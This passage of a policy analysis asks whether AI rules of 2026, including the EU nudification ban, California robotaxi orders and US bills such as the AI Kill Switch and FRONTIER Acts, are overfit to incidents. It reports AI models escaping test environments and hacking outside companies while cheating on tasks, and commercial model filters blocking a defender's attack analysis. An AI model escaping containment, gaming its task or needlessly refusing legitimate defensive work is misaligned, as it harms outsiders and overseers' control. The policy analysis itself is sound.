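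The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider can break the ban either by intending the system to make such material or by failing to install adequate safeguards when the system's design makes that result foreseeable and reproducible. A company therefore can't avoid the ban by selling a general image generator instead of a "nudifier". The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

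Many of the images that caused the scandal still seem to fall outside the ban. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* describes the scandal as one about pictures of real people in bikinis. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude images but did put people in revealing clothes. The *Flash Report* by the non-profit AI Forensics found that 55% of the images of people it examined from Grok showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini.

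That percentage doesn't measure how many images the ban misses. Some pictures may have shown fictional people or people who had consented. The definition of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks, so the ban may also cover some pictures of people in skimpy swimwear. Eunews repeats an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that Grok made three million "sexually explicit" images, but the center also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, so the ban may cover fewer than three million.

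The ban is partly mistargeted as a response to what users were doing on X, but it is well aimed at Grok's own website and app and at dedicated nudification apps. Grok's website and app could make far more explicit images than Grok did on X, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Dedicated nudification apps had existed since at least 2019.

The ban is also limited because the AI Act's definition of a deployer, its term for someone who uses an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional use. A teenager at home who uses an app to undress a classmate in a photograph is probably outside the ban, so its effect depends mainly on the companies that supply the tools. Some news reports have missed this limit. For example, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose.

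### Robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety, and accused Cruise of withholding video of the dragging.

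The suspension stopped all of Cruise's driverless cars in California, whatever fault they might have had. This was much wider than an order overfit to the collision, which would have required only a change to how the cars behave after hitting someone. Cruise made that change in November, when it recalled 950 cars to update their software. But the suspension applied only to Cruise. Waymo continued to operate, and the order gave it no new duty to check whether its own cars could drag someone.

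In 2026 the DMV first tried a more limited response to Waymo. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the company faced restrictions and took corrective action after its cars drove into active construction zones on 18 May. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Another car appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break. The DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways until the company shows it has corrected the problem.

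The order should prevent a repeat on freeways, and it covers freeway failures that have not happened yet. It doesn't cover construction sites on city streets or other companies' cars. It could be an overreaction if human drivers, who take over some of the journeys, cause more harm on freeways than Waymo's cars would have. But the DMV had evidence that the problem recurs, because a similar failure happened less than six months after the first, despite the earlier measures.

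### What narrow rules do well

A narrow rule can pass when a broad one can't. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the broader AB 1064 on the same day, so California could have ended up with neither if its legislators had insisted on AB 1064. A popular narrow rule can also help a less popular bill pass. The Digital Omnibus added the nudification ban but postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. In *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, accepts that the harms are severe but objects that legislators put the ban into a bill presented as technical simplification.

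Speed is a weaker argument for narrow rules than the table suggests. The FCC and the DMV acted within weeks because they could apply broad powers they already had. The 1991 telephone law predates modern voice cloning, but its phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" was general enough to cover it. Without an existing broad law, even a narrow rule may take a year or more.

Some narrow rules are easy to enforce. Anyone can see whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway, whereas deciding whether a company's safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" takes expertise and time. But a narrow rule isn't always easy to enforce. A day after the nudification ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*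 (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it. One day is too soon to judge the ban, but the authorities had known the starting date for months.

Some of these harms also keep happening, which is a reason to write narrow rules. Families have sued both Character.AI and OpenAI over suicides, and anyone with a photograph can repeat the abuse users committed with Grok.

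### Do narrow laws add up?

A series of narrow laws may eventually cover most of the harm, because common types of incident tend to occur first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology can cause ten types of incident. One type accounts for half of all incidents, and the other nine share the rest equally. After five incidents, legislators pass a law against each type they have seen, and each law works perfectly.

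If incidents occur independently, the probability that a type with share *p* appears among the first five is 1 − (1 − *p*)^5. This is about 97% for the common type and 25% for each of the others. On average, the laws will cover only about three of the ten types but will prevent 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 61%, of later incidents. Counting uncovered types therefore overstates the gaps in the laws.

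This method's weakness is that each type of harm has to happen once before anyone legislates against it. That may be tolerable for nuisance calls, but not for a type of incident that could kill thousands the first time it happens. The calculation also depends on the types of harm staying the same, and new AI capabilities can create new ones.

Laws that regulate different points in the same chain can also cover harms that the others miss. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the EU's Digital Services Act applies to Grok on X, because X is a large online platform, but not to standalone nudification apps. The new ban covers those apps. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce broad risks, including gender-based violence, so it may apply to bikini images that the ban excludes. Another EU rule requires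 people and companies that use AI professionally to label deepfakes, but a label does little to help a woman whose colleagues are sharing the image.

Additional laws help less when they exclude the same cases. The US Take It Down Act of 2025, which criminalises publishing intimate images without consent, also largely excludes pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a person harmed by a fake bikini picture gains little from having both laws. In Germany, AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* argues that European and national rules are poorly coordinated and leave gaps.

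State chatbot laws differ more from one another. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) lists California, Utah, New York and Maine among the states that acted in 2025. New York required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thinking before California did. Utah regulated mental-health chatbots, and Maine addressed businesses whose chatbots might be mistaken for humans. Together these laws address more problems than any one of them does, but Utah's law protects a teenager in Maine only if companies apply the same safeguards everywhere.

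Companies sometimes go further than a rule requires. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in every market after the DMV's order, which covered only California. X blocked edits worldwide that put real people in revealing clothing, months before the EU adopted a ban that mostly doesn't cover such images. A month after Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, which the law did not require. These measures fill some of the gaps in the rules, but companies can withdraw them when attention fades.

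Some of the rules have become wider. California restricted Waymo after the May incidents, but banned its cars from all freeways only after they had entered another construction area. The EU's nudification ban first focused on "nudifier apps", but the final text also covers general-purpose systems without adequate safeguards. The FCC also tried to widen its rules in 2024, proposing that broadcasters disclose AI-generated content in political advertisements, but it had not adopted the proposal when the administration changed in January 2025. The AI Act requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices every year, so it could later propose extending the EU's ban to the bikini images.

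## Did the US response to the AI incidents of 2026 fit only those incidents?

The US response was mostly not limited to those incidents. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law in response to them, and the response consisted of temporary orders, voluntary commitments and bills. Most of the bills cover more than break-ins, and some began as drafts written before the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cite that break-in, but the bill might not have applied to it.

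### From Mythos to the midterms

The year's first shock came from a model's capabilities, before it had done any harm. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave some companies early access so that they could fix flaws in their own software. According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, major companies with access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. Some officials then proposed strict licensing. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, wanted developers to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new drug.

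The executive order that followed in early June was much milder, beginning a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government before releasing them. Less than two weeks later, the administration changed course and used export controls to cut off access to Mythos worldwide. OpenAI also delayed its latest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request, according to *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

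The June restrictions were narrow, since they applied to particular models and concerned only hacking. They may also have missed much of the danger from hacking. Anthropic said that the vulnerability behind the government's decision was present in many openly available models, which the restrictions did not cover.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had left an internal test environment, reached the internet, and then entered Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on the task OpenAI had set them. Klonick reports that they took tens of thousands of automated actions before anyone noticed, and that OpenAI had lowered their guardrails for the test.

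Other companies soon disclosed similar events. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Models from Meta and Google also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

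Pressure on Congress grew in September, only partly because of the break-ins. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) links the alarm to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone within a few years. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll from that month in which half of US adults wanted to pause AI development.

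Campaigners drew general conclusions from the incidents. On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote to the Senate's leaders. Their letter (ARI, 2026) cited the summer's incidents but asked for binding safety standards and independent audits for all advanced AI, including models that companies use only internally. Birkland would call this an attempt to expand the issue.

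The expansion did not produce a law. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its election recess, and that President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to controls and audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

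Like the agencies that dealt with the robocalls and the robotaxis, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act without a new law because it already had broad powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act cover the break-in?

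The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. A company is covered only if it also offers such technology to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

These companies would have to be able to stop the system, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts and shut the system down altogether. They would also have to report any "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is covered if an AI system does any of the following:

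- sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and so causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

But these events count only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses. OpenAI's models were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so the exemption might cover the incident that the sponsors cite.

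The exemption may well exclude the break-in, but the bill's wording can be defensibly read either way. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and it is hard to call an environment controlled once the models have left it. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing" or say that it must be controlled, so a company could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test, wherever the models ended up. The government could reply that nobody can make a stranger's servers part of a test without asking.

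Even without the exemption, the break-in would not clearly fit any of the categories. Klonick mentions no deaths and no loss close to $100 million, so the category most likely to apply is loss of control. OpenAI could argue that its models pursued the goal it had set, completing the task, by a method it had not intended. The government could reply that cheating is a different goal from solving the problem.

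The bill's main requirement, a shutdown switch, would probably not have helped either. Klonick's account doesn't suggest that OpenAI was unable to stop its models, but someone has to notice a problem before using the switch. The reporting deadline might have changed little, because OpenAI published its account five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

The Kill Switch Act is therefore better described as mistargeted than as overfit. The draft is dated 13 July, which helps explain why. The exemption was sensible without the break-in in mind, because developers provoke their models into misbehaving in tests all the time, and a duty to report every result would overwhelm the department with paperwork and discourage testing. But the summer's disclosures showed that a test could harm outsiders. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google also happened during tests, so a broad reading of the exemption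 would exclude them too. The sponsors could fix this by adding a sentence that ends the exemption when a model enters someone else's system without permission.

The bill fits the Mythos case no better. In Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, the sponsors say that it addresses the problems caused by both incidents and note that officials had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic's models. But the bill would let Homeland Security order a shutdown or a lesser measure only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". In June the government was worried about what hackers might do with the models, and it could not have used this power on that basis unless a covered incident had already occurred.

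Some of the bill's supporters seem to have expected a wider power. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill as letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only as something for officials to consider when they decide which controls companies must have.

The emergency power is strong where it does apply. A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must comply in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill could be useful if a future model resists shutdown, even though it is a poor response to the incidents of 2026. The 1962 requirement for proof that drugs work was similarly useful despite being a poor fit for the incident that prompted it.

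### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, the same day as the Kill Switch Act, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced a broader, bipartisan bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the AI policy group Canary, names the co-sponsors as Peters, Franklin, Subramanyam and Houchin. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

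The sponsors took it from a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered the larger draft on 4 June, six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. We can therefore compare a proposal from before an incident with a version from just after it.

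According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill's sponsors cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours, extended some duties to developers with no revenue, and added a power to suspend dangerous models. They also narrowed the part that overrides state laws and dropped protections for whistleblowers. None of these changes limited the bill to break-ins. The break-in may not even have caused them, because the sponsors had seven weeks to revise the draft and the text is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission. The break-in more likely affected the bill's timing than its design.

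The duties increase with a developer's size, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an annual independent audit |
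| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures continuously |

The break-in would probably have been reportable under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill counts "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even during testing. Its only exemption is for a model that deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to provoke deception. *Congress moves at tech pace* takes loss of control to include any escape from a test environment. That is a natural reading, but the bill does not define the term, and the commentary calls on the sponsors to define it.

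It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the break-in. The auditor of a large developer would mainly check whether the company had followed its own safety framework. That framework must cover the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and decisions about internal use, but it isn't specifically required to cover keeping a model inside a test environment. Officials could add that when they set minimum requirements, and a good outside assessor might ask about it anyway.

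The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The Secretary could act before the incident happened, which Homeland Security could not do under the Kill Switch Act. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

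One clause does seem to address an event of 2026, the government's own reaction to Mythos. The bill makes these orders the only way any federal official can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been in force in June, the administration could not have used export controls on those grounds. It would have had to give written reasons, state what Anthropic must do to have the order lifted, and defend the order at a hearing if Anthropic asked for one.

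OpenAI supports the requirement for independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). The costliest duties fall on only about five companies, presumably including OpenAI. This makes its support harder to explain as an attempt to put a heavier burden on smaller rivals, though companies sometimes welcome rules for that reason, as Blankfein's remark about a moat suggests.

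### Liability, testing and a ban

The proposal closest to being overfit is a liability bill introduced by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). At a hearing on 30 September, the day before that report, Hawley said that AI agents were products and that their makers should pay if an agent crashed a hospital's systems or shut down a bank. His argument applies to many kinds of harm, but the bill addresses only hacking.

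Roll Call reports that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Whether this would have deterred the break-in depends largely on what counts as reckless. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a company that had made an honest mistake in setting up a test might escape liability. After the summer's disclosures, a developer would find it harder to claim that it did not know this could happen.

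Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that hacking laws may also require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm whether or not it was careless. Any approach that relies on lawsuits also needs a willing plaintiff, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded to the break-in by thanking OpenAI's team and calling the event "mind-blowing". In October Trahan proposed a more general bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

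Hawley introduced his other bill, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, in September 2025, before the incidents. It would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which could include loss of control, the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. That list is too broad to be overfit to a break-in. In a letter that Solender describes, the senators cited the "rogue AI agent swarms" of 2026 as a reason to hold a vote. The incidents gave them a new argument for a bill they had already written, as thalidomide did for Senator Kefauver.

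Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, working with Majority Leader John Thune, tried to write a more general law. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it the following week. Reuters (2026) reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that negotiators discussed a duty of care that would let the Secretary of Commerce ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

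A duty of care, like the 1938 drug law, does not depend on guessing the next failure, but it is harder to agree on than a narrow rule. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said a committee could now take up the bill only in the session between the election and the new Congress.

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Critics mostly object that the bill is an overreaction,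 so showing that it covers many dangers would not answer them.

By September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In December, AI bills, including ones on kill switches, were still waiting in committee while members planned for January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could then correct the testing exemption.

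### Five harms other than a break-in

The table shows what each proposal would do about five other harms that AI could cause. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's weights so that anyone can download, alter and run the model. The entries for the Senate talks are tentative because the negotiators had not agreed on a bill.

| Proposal | Biological misuse | Open-weight release | Harm to a child | Infrastructure failure | Internal use of an unreleased model |
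|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Mostly after ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Very little | Probably nothing | Covered, once it has happened | Covered in part, but testing is exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Covered | Risk report required before release | Left to other laws | Cyberattacks and loss of control only | Covered |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | Not covered | Hacking only | Not covered | Hacking only | Hacking only |
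| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Tests for use by foreign adversaries | Tests might reveal the danger | Probably nothing | Tests would probably cover it | Depends on when testing starts |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | Probably covered | Government might block release | Unclear | Probably covered | Unclear |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Banned or paused models only | Banned or paused models only | Very little | Banned or paused models only | Banned or paused models only |

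The two House bills differ most clearly on biological misuse. The FRONTIER Act expressly covers help with biological weapons that is not publicly available, and its reporting and assessment requirements apply before anyone is hurt. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a dangerous user's account, but the government could generally use its emergency power only after a disaster.

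No proposal deals well with an open-weight release, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The FRONTIER Act comes closest. It treats the release of weights as a substantial modification, so the developer would have to publish a new risk assessment by the time of release. The government might also block a release that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could raise, but not lower, the amount of computing power at which the bill applies. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside it.

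The gap in protections for children is partly deliberate. The FRONTIER Act leaves in place state laws that protect minors, such as California's SB 243, and the coalition that wrote to the Senate treated child safety as a subject for additional rules. A federal law on catastrophic risk can reasonably leave out teenagers' use of chatbots, as long as legislators don't assume that no further AI laws are needed.

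The Kill Switch Act is broader than the FRONTIER Act on infrastructure. Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid makes a simple mistake and causes a blackout that costs $2 billion. The Kill Switch Act would cover it, because the bill includes any unintended conduct that does enough damage. The FRONTIER Act might not, because its definition of catastrophic risk is limited to cases where a model helps with a weapon, commits a crime or cyberattack autonomously, or evades control.

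Internal use matters because companies often run their most capable models for months before releasing them. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would normally send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months. The Kill Switch Act would apply only to companies that already sell access to a powerful model, so it would not cover a laboratory with no products.

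Together, the two House bills would cover most of these harms, but Congress could not pass both without changes because they conflict. One lets Homeland Security shut down models, while the other gives Commerce the sole power to act against imminent catastrophic risks. A company that received an order from Homeland Security after a serious incident might argue in court that only Commerce could have issued it.

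### What should Congress learn from the break-in?

Klonick, a law professor, thinks lawmakers should treat the break-in as ordinary corporate negligence. OpenAI lowered its models' guardrails, failed to contain the models, and then described the result in a way that advertised how capable they were. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the event "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick argues that kill switches address the danger OpenAI described, a machine that is too powerful, and writes instead that "Congress should regulate the door." She wants incident reporting, independent audits of testing practices, liability for harm to outsiders, and security standards for internal tests. She also warns that a poor rule would be hard to replace, like the cookie notices that websites still display.

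Her proposals would fit the July break-in better than the Kill Switch Act does. The standards for internal tests could be overfit if adopted alone, but reporting, audits and liability can deal with many other failures. Her complaint that most existing and proposed rules ignore internal use was fair, although the FRONTIER Act, introduced six days before her article, covers it.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against existential risk from AI, thinks the main lesson is about loss of control. According to Klonick, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti argued that the breach showed the threat of superintelligent AI and again called for an international ban on developing it. Connor Leahy, who runs the organisation's US branch, endorsed the Kill Switch Act as a step in the right direction.

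The break-in shows that a model can harm outsiders while pursuing an ordinary goal, as safety researchers had predicted. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the models were trying to cheat on a test and there is no report that they resisted being stopped. Schauer and Zeckhauser would say that extending the lesson that far reaches into the penumbra. Miotti may still be right, but the argument has to rest mainly on how AI is likely to behave as it becomes more capable, which one incident cannot establish.

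Anthropic's assessment of its own cases partly supports both Klonick and ControlAI. A configuration mistake let the models reach the internet, which is a failure of containment. But Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Better containment would have prevented those break-ins, but it would do less about a model that behaves recklessly after a customer has deliberately given it internet access.

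In an opinion article for CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, the technology consultant Brian Williamson argues instead that hasty rules could deprive defenders of the models they need, while determined attackers would ignore the rules. He cites Hugging Face, which turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, when the safety filters of commercial models stopped it from using those models to analyse the attack.

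This is a good reason to give defenders access to capable models, but a poor argument against legislation. The filters that hindered Hugging Face were the companies' own, and Williamson does not suggest that any law required them. OpenAI later let Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted users access to its models' defensive capabilities, so a company can relax its filters for defenders without removing them for everyone. Williamson also bases his conclusion that AI defence matches AI offence largely on one incident, though he warns legislators against doing the same.

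Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubt that the next shock will resemble Mythos. They expect trouble from models that help people make biological weapons, from open-weight models whose safeguards attackers can remove, and from a shortage of computing power. In their view, Mythos was fairly easy to handle because software companies could find and patch flaws within weeks of receiving it. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer to produce, and the government cannot undo an open-weight release or retrieve chips that have left the country.

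The first evidence after their article came out on 22 July went against them. The incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed over the following weeks were also break-ins. So *p*, the probability in the earlier example that the next incident is of the same type, looked high in the second half of 2026. A narrow rule about containing models during tests would have applied often.

However, that estimate of *p* depends on what companies were looking for. The Hugging Face break-in gave every developer a reason to search its records for cases where models had reached outside systems, but no new reason to search for cases where they had helped with pathogens. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials respond to the dangers they happen to learn about and fail to regulate the ones companies conceal. If no law requires a company to report a dangerous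 biological capability, its executives might decide not to disclose it after seeing how the government treated Anthropic in June.

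## Would rules written before an incident fit better?

Rules written before an incident would not necessarily fit better. By July 2026 the EU, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, but probably none of them clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Legislators who act early can't copy the details of an accident that hasn't happened, but they may still fit their rule to a disaster they imagine or to the technology of the time.

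### The EU's definition of a serious incident

The European Commission designed its 2021 proposal for the AI Act around AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Member states began discussing systems without a fixed purpose before ChatGPT appeared, but the chapter on general-purpose models took its final shape only in 2023. It distinguishes an AI model, essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, a model set up for some use. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

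For these models, the negotiators relied on the definition of "serious incident" already written for AI systems. It covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, tests the break-in against each kind in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

| Harm in the definition | Did the break-in qualify? |
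|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to a person's health | No |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No, because Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law |
| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Apparently not, since nothing on the public record points to a serious enough breach |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, because "property" seems to mean physical objects |

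These are mostly harms a defective product might cause. A faulty medical device can injure a patient and a faulty industrial robot can wreck a factory, but a model that steals passwords may do neither.

The Commission noticed the problem a year before the break-in. Its guidelines of July 2025 add "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model, including cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from the word "self" that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains a similar provision with a five-day deadline. But neither document binds a court. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents does not help either because, as the law firm Freshfields points out, it covers only high-risk systems.

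Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applied to the models at all. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. But that exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a contained test. LawAI thinks the better argument for coverage is that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly released on 9 July, before the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Once Sol had triggered the duty to report, OpenAI would have had to describe the unreleased model's part too. That argument won't be available if the next incident involves only unreleased models.

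OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It reported the hijacking of a German wiki by agents, but TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation that report was meant to satisfy. The definition is vague enough to give a company a good deal of choice about what to report.

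### Thresholds based on computing power

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models need a way to identify them in advance. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, and more compute has usually produced a more capable model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train.

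Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

His objection soon looked stronger. Between the legislature's vote and the veto, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that gave better answers by reasoning at length first. This approach, called inference scaling, uses more computing power when the model runs, which a threshold for training compute does not cover. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists among the notable frontier models of that spring.

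A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters a model uses for each token (a small piece of text), times the number of tokens in its training data. The model underlying R1 used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The further training that turned it into R1 added comparatively little. R1's total was about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and a third of the EU's. The EU can still designate a model below its threshold, but SB 1047 would not initially have covered R1.

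The threshold fitted how developers improved their models in 2023, which was mainly through larger training runs. Yet SB 53, Wiener's narrower bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations, as does New York's RAISE Act.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell defend compute thresholds for light duties such as registration. They argue that a badly placed threshold would make some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, but that this is a small burden compared with the benefit of better information about frontier models. This argument addresses models that the threshold catches by mistake, but cheaper training can let dangerous models fall below the threshold, and companies wouldn't have to register those.

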